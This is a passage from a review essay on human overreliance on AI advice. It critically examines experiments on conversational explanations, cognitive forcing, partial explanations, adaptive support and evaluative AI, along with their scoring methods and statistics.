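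The published averages suggest that people without relevant cases got a score of zero. When someone has disagreed with the AI, her final accuracy on those cases is a weighted average of her RAIR and RSR, so it should lie between the two. In the evaluative chat group, this accuracy averaged 0.55, higher than both the group's RAIR (0.52) and its RSR (0.26). Zeros for people without relevant cases would explain this by pulling down the average RAIR and RSR. This is not proof, since each average may cover slightly different people. The data and code are public as *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), so other researchers can check.

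The rule matters a lot. Suppose two groups are equally hard to mislead, in that people in both keep a right answer half the time when the AI contradicts it. People in group A have a 50% chance of judging each of the three applicants correctly on their own, while people in group B have a 25% chance. About 13% of group A and 42% of group B will then judge all three applicants wrong, so they will have no right answer to lose.

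| Score for people without relevant cases | RSR of group A | RSR of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero | 0.44 | 0.29 |

With zeros, group B looks much easier to mislead, although it resists wrong advice just as well.

Something similar may have happened in Delft. Aishwarya found that, even before seeing the AI's advice on an application, people with either scripted chat agreed with it significantly more often than the group without explanations. They therefore had fewer disagreements with the AI, and more of them probably never had a correct initial answer that the AI contradicted. Part of the drop in RSR from 0.57 to 0.23 may come from how RSR is scored.

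It also rules out a simple check on whether people could tell good advice from bad. RAIR and RSR should add up to 1 for someone who switches at random, and to more than 1 for someone who can tell the difference. In Delft the sums were 0.92 without explanations, 0.79 with the dashboard, 0.83 with the scripted chat, 0.78 with the evaluative chat, and 0.59 with GPT-4. Sums below 1 would normally mean that people were more willing to switch when the AI was wrong, but counting missing cases as zeros would also push the sum below 1, even if people switched at random. The acceptance rates calculated above avoid this problem because everyone received seven right and three wrong recommendations.

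The early agreement also suggests that, after a few applications, people with a chat started judging applicants the way the AI did. Aishwarya counts this as a benefit and calls it passive learning. But an officer who learns to judge like an AI that is wrong 30% of the time will also learn some of its mistakes. She will then make them before she sees any advice, so her RSR will not reflect the AI's influence.

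### Was it the conversation?

No group in the Delft experiment saw a static explanation, since even the dashboard had tabs and a what-if tool. The rise in agreement from 74% to between 85% and 89% could have come from seeing any explanation, interactive or not. A printed page with a SHAP chart and a counterfactual might have had the same effect. The experiment is good evidence that these packages of explanations made people more compliant, but it can't separate the effect of interactivity from that of explanation.

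It does allow a comparison between clicking through a dashboard's tabs and chatting. The differences were small, and the dashboard and the two scripted chats did not differ significantly on any measure of reliance. Prompting people to revisit their own reasons, which was meant to make them more critical, made no significant difference either.

The only significant difference in RSR between interfaces was between the dashboard (0.29) and GPT-4 (0.11). The scripted chats scored 0.23 and 0.26, neither significantly different from GPT-4. He and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and sample size for the first four groups, and they describe the GPT-4 group as a follow-up. They recruited that group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to GPT-4 or the dashboard. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how used to chatbots they were when they took part.

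The GPT-4 group also looked at different explanations. People in the scripted chats opened the graph of a feature's general effect an average of about 14 times each, compared with fewer than four times in the GPT-4 group. The GPT-4 group made more use of the what-if tool, the counterfactual and the SHAP chart. He and colleagues suspect that the fixed order of the scripted menus led people to the graph, whereas the GPT-4 chat shuffled its suggested questions. If seeing how a feature works across many applicants helps people notice an odd prediction, opening the graph less often could have caused some of the GPT-4 group's extra overreliance.

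Free typing also let people ask for the chatbot's opinion, which no tab offered. The 61 people in the GPT-4 group sent 1,946 messages. About 40% were based on the suggested questions, but some asked questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If the chatbot backs the AI's prediction, an officer may treat its reply as a second opinion, even though both come from the same system.

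Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that the timing, tone, persona and history of a conversation are part of what makes an explanation work, and that researchers should study them as such. By that standard, replacing a scripted chat with GPT-4 changes too many things at once to show whether people in the Delft study responded to the fluent wording, the freedom to ask questions, the opinions or the different mix of explanations. The result is also weak evidence about chatbots based on today's much more capable models. A better model might give the officer a warning that the AI's reasons look weak, or a more convincing defence of a wrong prediction.

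### Longer sessions, but no measure of workload

People took longest with the GPT-4 chat, at 62 minutes, and significantly longer with either scripted chat than with the dashboard. He and colleagues did not report workload, so the experiment can't show whether the chats took more mental effort. People using the GPT-4 chat probably spent some of their time waiting, since it called the model an average of 13 times for each application. The scripted chats made people click through a series of menus to reach what the dashboard showed under a tab.

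The slow interface may partly explain the GPT-4 group's higher overreliance, because longer sessions meant lower hourly pay. Everyone got £4 for a task that the researchers expected to take half an hour, plus 5p for each correct decision. At 62 minutes, that comes to just over £4 an hour, about half the intended rate. If people weigh the effort of checking against the reward, as the maze experiments suggest, then someone who is 50 minutes into a badly paid task has little reason to question the AI for another 5p.

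### Did people understand the AI better?

The hypothesis tests in the Delft paper do not support the abstract's claim that the chat can give people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard does. They barely support its claim that the chat can also produce higher trust than the dashboard.

He and colleagues predicted that the scripted chats would beat the dashboard on understanding, but they found no significant difference on any of their measures. In Aishwarya's thesis, whether the dashboard or the scripted chat had the higher average depended on the question. When asked whether they understood why the system gave particular explanations, people rated the dashboard at 4.13 out of 5, the scripted chat at 3.95 and the evaluative chat at 4.03. When asked whether the explanations helped them understand which features mattered, they rated the scripted chat slightly higher than the dashboard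 (4.24 against 4.09).

The claim about trust is based on a questionnaire scale that measured how understandable and predictable the system seemed. The dashboard scored 3.67 out of 5, and the two scripted chats scored 3.78 and 3.79. This difference was not significant either, though the paper reports it as partial support. Aishwarya's thesis reports no significant difference between the dashboard and the chat in understanding, trust or reliance for the same four groups.

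The only significant difference in understanding was that people in the GPT-4 group scored lower than those with the dashboard or the scripted chats on what the paper calls objective feature understanding. This measure compares the three features that people said had most influenced *their own* decision with the features that mattered most to the AI. A high score means that someone's reasons resemble the AI's, but not necessarily that they understand the AI. An officer who knows that the AI gives income the most weight, but thinks it should focus on debts, would get a low score.

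The result is still worrying on this reading, because people who used GPT-4 seem to have adopted the AI's answers without its reasoning. They agreed with the AI as often as people who used the scripted chat, but their reasons were less like the AI's.

### An illusion that nobody tested

He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces caused overreliance by creating an illusion of explanatory depth. This is reasonable, but they did not test it, for example by asking people to explain the AI and seeing whether their confidence fell.

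They rely instead on correlations. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the features tended to have a lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29), as did people who found the explanations useful (−0.30). If an illusion of understanding were responsible, people who really understood the features should have been less prone to overreliance. But objective feature understanding was also negatively correlated with RSR (−0.30). This is unsurprising, since that measure partly reflects agreement with the AI's reasons, but it means that the data can't separate false understanding from real understanding.

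A general tendency to trust automated systems could also explain part of the pattern. People with more of this tendency rated their understanding higher and had a lower RSR. They may have given more generous ratings and accepted more advice.

The confidence data do not fit well with the idea that chat made people feel they understood more than they did. That illusion should have made them more confident in their decisions than the group without explanations, but they were only slightly more confident on average, and the difference was not significant. In the GPT-4 group, confidence in final decisions rose over the first few applications and then fell, so people may have become more cautious with experience. That group also had the lowest RSR, so any added caution either came too late or did not affect what people did.

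### A chatbot against written answers

A newer experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation, because both groups worked with the same explanations. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people with work experience in decision-making roles to predict how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and curves showing how temperature, wind, time of day and other features had affected it. One group could ask a chatbot based on an OpenAI language model for help with the curves, while the other could open a page of written questions and answers on the same topics.

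Kruschel and colleagues trained the AI on too little data so that it made mistakes a layperson could spot. For example, it predicted more rentals in strong wind. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the AI got badly wrong, and learned the true number of rentals after each. They then made predictions without the help or feedback, for a bonus of up to £8. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the AI worked and eight about where it went wrong.

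The two groups did about equally well. Working backwards from the published test results gives a rough range for the true difference on each measure, with 95% confidence:

| | Chatbot | Written answers | Plausible effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the AI works, share correct | 0.50 | 0.47 | 9 points worse to 15 points better |
| Questions about where it goes wrong, share correct | 0.34 | 0.31 | 7 points worse to 13 points better |
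| Average prediction error (bicycles) | 100.73 | 97.87 | 10 fewer to 15 more |

The experiment by Kruschel and colleagues was too small to establish that the chatbot has only a small effect, though a larger experiment might well confirm this. They write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the observed effect is so small, but an effect measured on 42 people is very uncertain. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of around 0.9 standard deviations. The data are compatible with the chatbot helping people correctly answer 13 more questions in every 100 about the AI's errors, which would be a worthwhile improvement, and with it making them do worse.

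People may also have hardly used either of the two kinds of help being compared. Kruschel and colleagues describe engagement with both as modest and suggest that the task may have been too simple to raise many questions. The curves already showed how the AI worked, so a chatbot had less to add than it would for a system whose workings are hidden.

In both groups, people's predictions were more accurate than the AI's, off by 99 bicycles on average compared with 121. In Delft, people did worse than the AI that advised them. The bicycle study gave people much more reason to be sceptical. The researchers told them that the model was imperfect, showed them its errors and rewarded accuracy more generously. They also chose a subject where common sense is a good guide. Everyone got explanations, feedback and some form of help, so we can't tell from the study which of these made the difference.

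The study also did not measure overreliance directly. An average error of 99 could come from a mix of people who corrected the AI's worst predictions and people who copied them. Participants no longer had the chatbot when the bonus was at stake, so the results show what they had learned from it, not how people behave when a chatbot is there to defend a wrong prediction. Kruschel and colleagues plan a full study that adds a group without any help and gives the AI a more realistic error rate.

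## Can design reduce overreliance without too much extra effort?

Several designs have made people accept wrong advice less often, but some also made them accept correct advice less often, and few experiments measured the extra effort well. It also matters what people spend that effort on. A good design would get the loan officer to spend more time checking the advice, for example by comparing an applicant's debts with the AI's reasons, without making her spend more time looking for the right tab or working out what a slider does.

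### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They argued that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the AI and follow it out of habit.

In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. A careful user could catch this error by comparing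 the list with the photograph.

Three designs forced people to slow down before they used the AI's advice and explanation:

- **On demand.** The advice stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
- **Update.** People answered without help, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** For 30 seconds, a message said that the AI was processing the image. Then the advice appeared.

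Two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of them added a note when the AI was unsure. Some people worked without AI.

| Average result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
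| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's whole wrong answer accepted | – | 30% | 26% |
| "I found this task difficult" (out of 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove. Overreliance on the whole answer, including the replacement ingredient, fell from 30% to 26%, but this could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people without AI.

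The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. But only about 44 people on average used each design that showed advice, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences.

Forcing also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right, which the overreliance figures don't measure. With forcing, people removed the right ingredient far more often when the AI was wrong, yet their accuracy over all meals barely changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the published averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that forcing made people more sceptical of both right and wrong advice.

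Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose forcing adds 19 percentage points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and takes away 5 when it is right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by 2.6 points (0.10 × 19 − 0.90 × 5 = −2.6). The two effects would balance at an error rate of about 21%. A bank whose AI is wrong less often than that might still want forcing if accepting a wrong recommendation did more harm than rejecting a right one.

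### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings only weakly support this. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their trust in the AI and their stated willingness to use the system were not significantly lower.

The claim rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted the AI or liked the system less did better on the meals the AI got wrong. They may have trusted it less because they had noticed its mistakes. If so, they gave low ratings partly because they checked well, and a more pleasant design would not necessarily do worse.

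Later work sometimes misdescribes the experiment's design. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes it as requiring users to consider why the AI might be wrong. None of the three designs did this. They required a click, an initial answer or a delay, so the results are not evidence for prompts that ask people to criticise advice.

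### Do people who enjoy thinking benefit more?

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with low and high need for cognition, the trait of enjoying mental effort. They worried that forcing might mostly help people already inclined to think carefully, widening the gap between the two groups.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait, and from 3% to 6% among people low in it. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two groups may have benefited equally. The increases differ by six percentage points, and the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about eight points. Both groups also improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at choosing which ingredient to remove. Correct choices rose from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait, and from 9% to 26% among people low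 in it.

The groups did differ in how they experienced the system. According to Cau and Spano, people low in need for cognition found the task more mentally demanding and the system more complex. People high in the trait liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, even though they generally did better at the task. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove forcing because the people who used it well rated it lower.

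Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Judging whether someone will become violent is much harder than noticing that the AI has missed the rice on a plate, and the extra time to think that forcing can provide doesn't give people the knowledge they need to recognise an error.

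### Leaving part of the explanation out

A partial explanation gives people some of the AI's reasoning and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this would get people to engage with the advice.

In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a set of points joined by lines with a number on each line. The length of a path is the sum of its numbers. If a path from A to D through B has lines of 3 and 4, and a path through C has lines of 2 and 6, the path through B is shorter, at 7 against 8, although its first line is longer. When an AI gives an answer, a full explanation can show the whole path, so the user only has to add up the numbers. A partial explanation might show the first half and leave the user to find the rest.

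In the other study, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. In both studies, everyone received a suggested solution along with either no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and the fewest with full ones. This is some evidence against the idea that people benefit from having to fill in the gaps. It fits the cost-benefit model better, because a complete path is easier to check than a partial one. A partial explanation may still be useful if a full one would be too long to read, or if the aim is to help people practise a skill.

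People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. Task difficulty also mattered. In a later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) writes that participants engaged with the cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. People often most need protection from bad advice in hard cases, so a design that works only when they feel capable will miss many of those cases.

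In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found a similar limit for feature-based explanations, which reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. In the maze experiments, however, highlighted paths helped on the hardest mazes. The results may differ because of what people need to know to check the advice. Anyone can see that a path goes through a wall, but the loan officer can't tell whether the AI has given debts too much weight unless she already knows how much they should count.

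### Choosing the help for each person and case

A forcing design works the same way for every decision, even when the AI is right and checking only takes up time. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, trained a program to choose a suitable kind of help for each decision. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. This program learned offline, meaning that it used recordings of earlier decisions and did not experiment on people while it learned.

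The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For someone who wants to become more flexible, for example, yoga and Pilates would be better than running and rope skipping. An exercise expert decided the right answers.

Before each decision, the program observed five things:

- whether the participant was low or high in need for cognition
- which consideration decided the case: exercise intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition
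- whether the AI's advice was right
- how accurate the participant had been so far on cases decided by the same consideration
- how well the participant had done on a few opening questions without help

The consideration had four possible values and every other factor had two, which makes 64 situations. In each one, the program could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

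The program's reward for each decision was

*r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*.

Here *p* is 1 if the participant makes the right decision and 0 otherwise, and *d* is 1 if the participant later answers a test question on the same consideration correctly without help. The number *λ* sets how the program weighs the two aims, from 0 (only accuracy now) to 1 (only learning).

The program kept a score, *Q*, for each kind of help in each situation. The accuracy version updated the score after every recorded decision:

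new *Q* = old *Q* + *α*(*r* − old *Q*).

The learning rate *α* sets how far one result moves the score. If the score is 0.60 and *α* is 0.1, a right decision raises it to 0.64 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.54. Over many decisions, the score approaches the share of decisions people get right with that kind of help in that situation. The program chooses the help with the highest score. The version that optimised learning also counted expected rewards from later decisions.

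The recordings came from 142 people who each made 24 decisions with one of the four kinds of help, or 3,408 decisions in all. These were spread over 64 situations and four kinds of help, so each score was based on only about 13 decisions on average. Some of the program's choices must therefore have been partly luck, so tests with new participants are essential.

### What the adaptive program achieved

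Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues ran two such tests, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people low and high in need for cognition were significantly more accurate with the version that optimised accuracy than with an AI that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger test, the accuracy version also did better than one that always showed only an explanation and one that chose the help at random.

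Some groups were more accurate than the AI. In the smaller test, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the AI. In the larger test, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI. These differences were statistically significant, but they were small and appeared in a different group each time.

A more serious problem is that the program had information about whether the AI's advice was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The accuracy version mostly showed recommendations when they were right, and often withheld them or put them behind a button when they were wrong. A real system with this information would not need to withhold anything, because with only two options to choose from, it could recommend the other one whenever its advice was wrong.

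In practice, a system has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right on 80. The officer follows all the advice she sees, and is right 60% of the time when she sees none. If the system withholds only the 20 wrong recommendations, she will get 80 + 12 = 92 right. If it instead withholds 12 of the wrong recommendations and 16 of the right ones, she will get 64 right with advice and about 17 right on the 28 applications she judges alone. Her total of 81 is barely better than the 80 she would get by following all the advice. The experiments show that people do better when a system hides its mistakes, but they don't show whether a real system could identify enough of those mistakes.

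The effort appears to have been acceptable, since ratings of mental demand, enjoyment and trust did not differ significantly between the versions in the larger test. This is unsurprising for the accuracy version, which reduced overreliance mainly by showing people less bad advice rather than by making them check it.

Optimising for learning was less successful. In the smaller test, people low in need for cognition learned more with the learning version than with the accuracy version, but no more than with ordinary recommendations and explanations. In the larger test, the learning version had no significant advantage over any other.

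### Thinking harder without relying less

Advice on demand may also reduce overreliance because some people rarely see the advice. In the recordings, when the advice was behind a button, people high in need for cognition opened it 52% of the time and people low in the trait only 21% of the time. People can't follow wrong advice they never see, but they also can't benefit from right advice. The same may have happened in the meal experiment, in which case some of the fall in overreliance came from people ignoring the AI without thinking any harder.

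Explanations without recommendations had the opposite effect. In the larger test, people low in need for cognition learned significantly more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, but they overrelied significantly more. Buçinca and colleagues take the extra learning as a sign that people thought harder about the explanations, which would mean that thinking harder did not prevent overreliance.

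The explanations of wrong advice were true but irrelevant to the person's goal. For example, someone who wanted flexibility might read that running would make the most of the intensity they were capable of. Careful readers could learn something true about running and still choose the wrong exercises. Buçinca and colleagues note that a favourable fact about one option may also have looked like a recommendation. A forcing design that gets the loan officer to study a misleading explanation could therefore make her more likely to accept a wrong recommendation to refuse a loan.

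Adapting help to the individual also raises ethical problems. A bank would have to record how much its officers like to think and how often they are wrong, and a manager could use this information against them. Buçinca and colleagues argue that workers should control what the system tracks. De Jong adds that a system that decides how much help a professional needs takes away some of her control over her development.

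### Six kinds of support for choosing a meal

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared a wider range of designs. They asked 108 people which of two meals would be better for the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes. Each person answered 20 questions in three steps: alone, after seeing an AI's choice, and after seeing one of six kinds of support. Eighteen people used each kind:

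- a written explanation
- a picture with the foods marked and labelled
- the AI's confidence, next to an estimate of how likely the person was to be right
- a form on which people rated their own confidence and the AI's
- questions from the AI about how the meals would affect blood sugar
- a chart of the person's and the AI's past performance

Before the extra support appeared, people were no better than chance at telling when to switch to the AI's choice. When the AI contradicted a right answer, they switched to its wrong choice in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When it contradicted a wrong answer, they switched to the right choice in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Most of the wrong advice they accepted (264 of 358 cases) matched a mistake they had already made on their own. A design that helps people only when they disagree with the AI would not address those mistakes.

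The paper contradicts itself, so it is hard to tell which kind of support worked. Improved accuracy is credited to the written explanations in some places and to the pictures in others. In the text, the AI's questions significantly reduced trust and made the system seem simpler, but in the results table those effects are listed for the performance chart. The most consistent finding is that people became more accurate after seeing the confidence figures. Even this is uncertain, because nobody got a third chance to answer without extra support, and some people may have improved just by looking again.

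Participants' comments suggest how support can expose errors. One participant noticed that the AI kept mentioning pizza when there was no pizza on the plate, and another leaned towards the other meal for the same reason. Chen and colleagues report that both had seen the AI's questions. The questions were meant to make people reflect, but here they seem to have helped by revealing that the AI had misread the picture.

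The study also provides little evidence about effort. Chen and colleagues calculated an "information load" for each kind of support, which was highest for the AI's questions and lowest for the confidence figures and the performance chart. This score describes the material rather than how hard people worked. The six groups did not differ significantly in their own ratings on a scale that combined cognitive load with the AI's consistency, but with 18 people in each group, the study could have detected only large differences.

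### Evidence for and against

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which helps people weigh their options without recommending one. As Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues describe it, the person makes an initial decision and then sees evidence for and against it. For example, if the loan officer said she was inclined to refuse, the system would show that the applicant's debts support refusal, while his savings and repayment record count against it. She could then ask for the evidence for and against approval, or a smaller loan.

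Showing users evidence for and against their own view, without a recommendation, should help counter the tendency to look only for supporting evidence, because users see opposing evidence without having to search for it. It also removes a recommendation they might otherwise accept out of habit. But users have more to read, and they may still give most weight to the evidence on their own side. They may also overrely on the system's evidence when it is misleading, as people did with explanations that came without recommendations.

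The evaluative chat in the Delft experiment did not reduce overreliance, but it tested only part of this idea because people also saw the AI's prediction. A proper test would compare showing people evidence for and against each option with giving them an ordinary recommendation based on the same facts, and measure how often they followed right and wrong advice in each case. Evaluative AI gives no explicit advice, so researchers would have to record which option its evidence favoured.

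### Showing a little first

Progressive disclosure, an older principle of interface design, means showing the few things most people need and letting them open the rest. The loan officer might first see the recommendation, its two main reasons and one counterfactual that doesn't change income. One button would open the full chart, and another would open the what-if tool. Sensible defaults complement this by giving her a useful explanation even if she never changes a setting.

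The evidence that good defaults and hiding minor details reduce overreliance is still indirect. The students in Karlsruhe became frustrated when they had to choose the settings for counterfactuals themselves, and good defaults would spare most users that work. Hiding minor details also made the bird explanations less overwhelming. But neither experiment tested whether people accepted wrong advice.

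The main risk of hiding part of an explanation is that the hidden part contains the evidence of an error. People low in need for cognition rarely opened advice on demand, so they may often leave a second layer of explanation unopened too. The first screen should show whatever is most likely to expose a mistake, such as a missing document or an unusual input, even if it had little influence on the AI's estimate. To test this, researchers could put that evidence on the first screen for half of the participants and behind a button for the rest.

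### Effort spent on checking and effort spent on the interface

These designs add different kinds of work. A 30-second delay takes almost no effort to operate, but it adds 20 minutes to the officer's work over 40 applications, whether or not she uses the time to think. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice adds a judgement to every case, and nearly all of that effort goes into assessing the application. Buttons and sliders may take less time, but she has to learn what they do.

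None of these experiments measured the effort of checking separately from the effort of operating the interface. The meal experiment came closest, because people rated task difficulty and system complexity separately. With forcing, they rated the system as more complex but the task as no more difficult. They also caught more errors, so some of them probably did more checking, although the ratings alone could mean that the interface caused the extra load and people checked no harder. A question about task difficulty may not capture how hard people worked.

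To separate the effort of using the interface from the effort of judging the application and the advice, researchers could first ask people to make the same clicks and edits on cases where the right answer is already marked. The effort on those cases would come from using the interface, since there is nothing to decide. Any additional effort on unmarked cases would mostly come from judging. Recording how long people spend on the controls and how long they spend reading would help check this.

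The balance is also likely to change with experience. With practice, people should find a tool easier to use, but they may also find it easier to ignore. De Jong warns that people may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, much as they dismiss familiar computer warnings. An experienced officer may also find it tedious to wait for advice she could assess at once, and she has little reason to use the pause if her bank measures her by the number of applications she completes. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, which is too short to show whether an officer would still check the advice after a few months.
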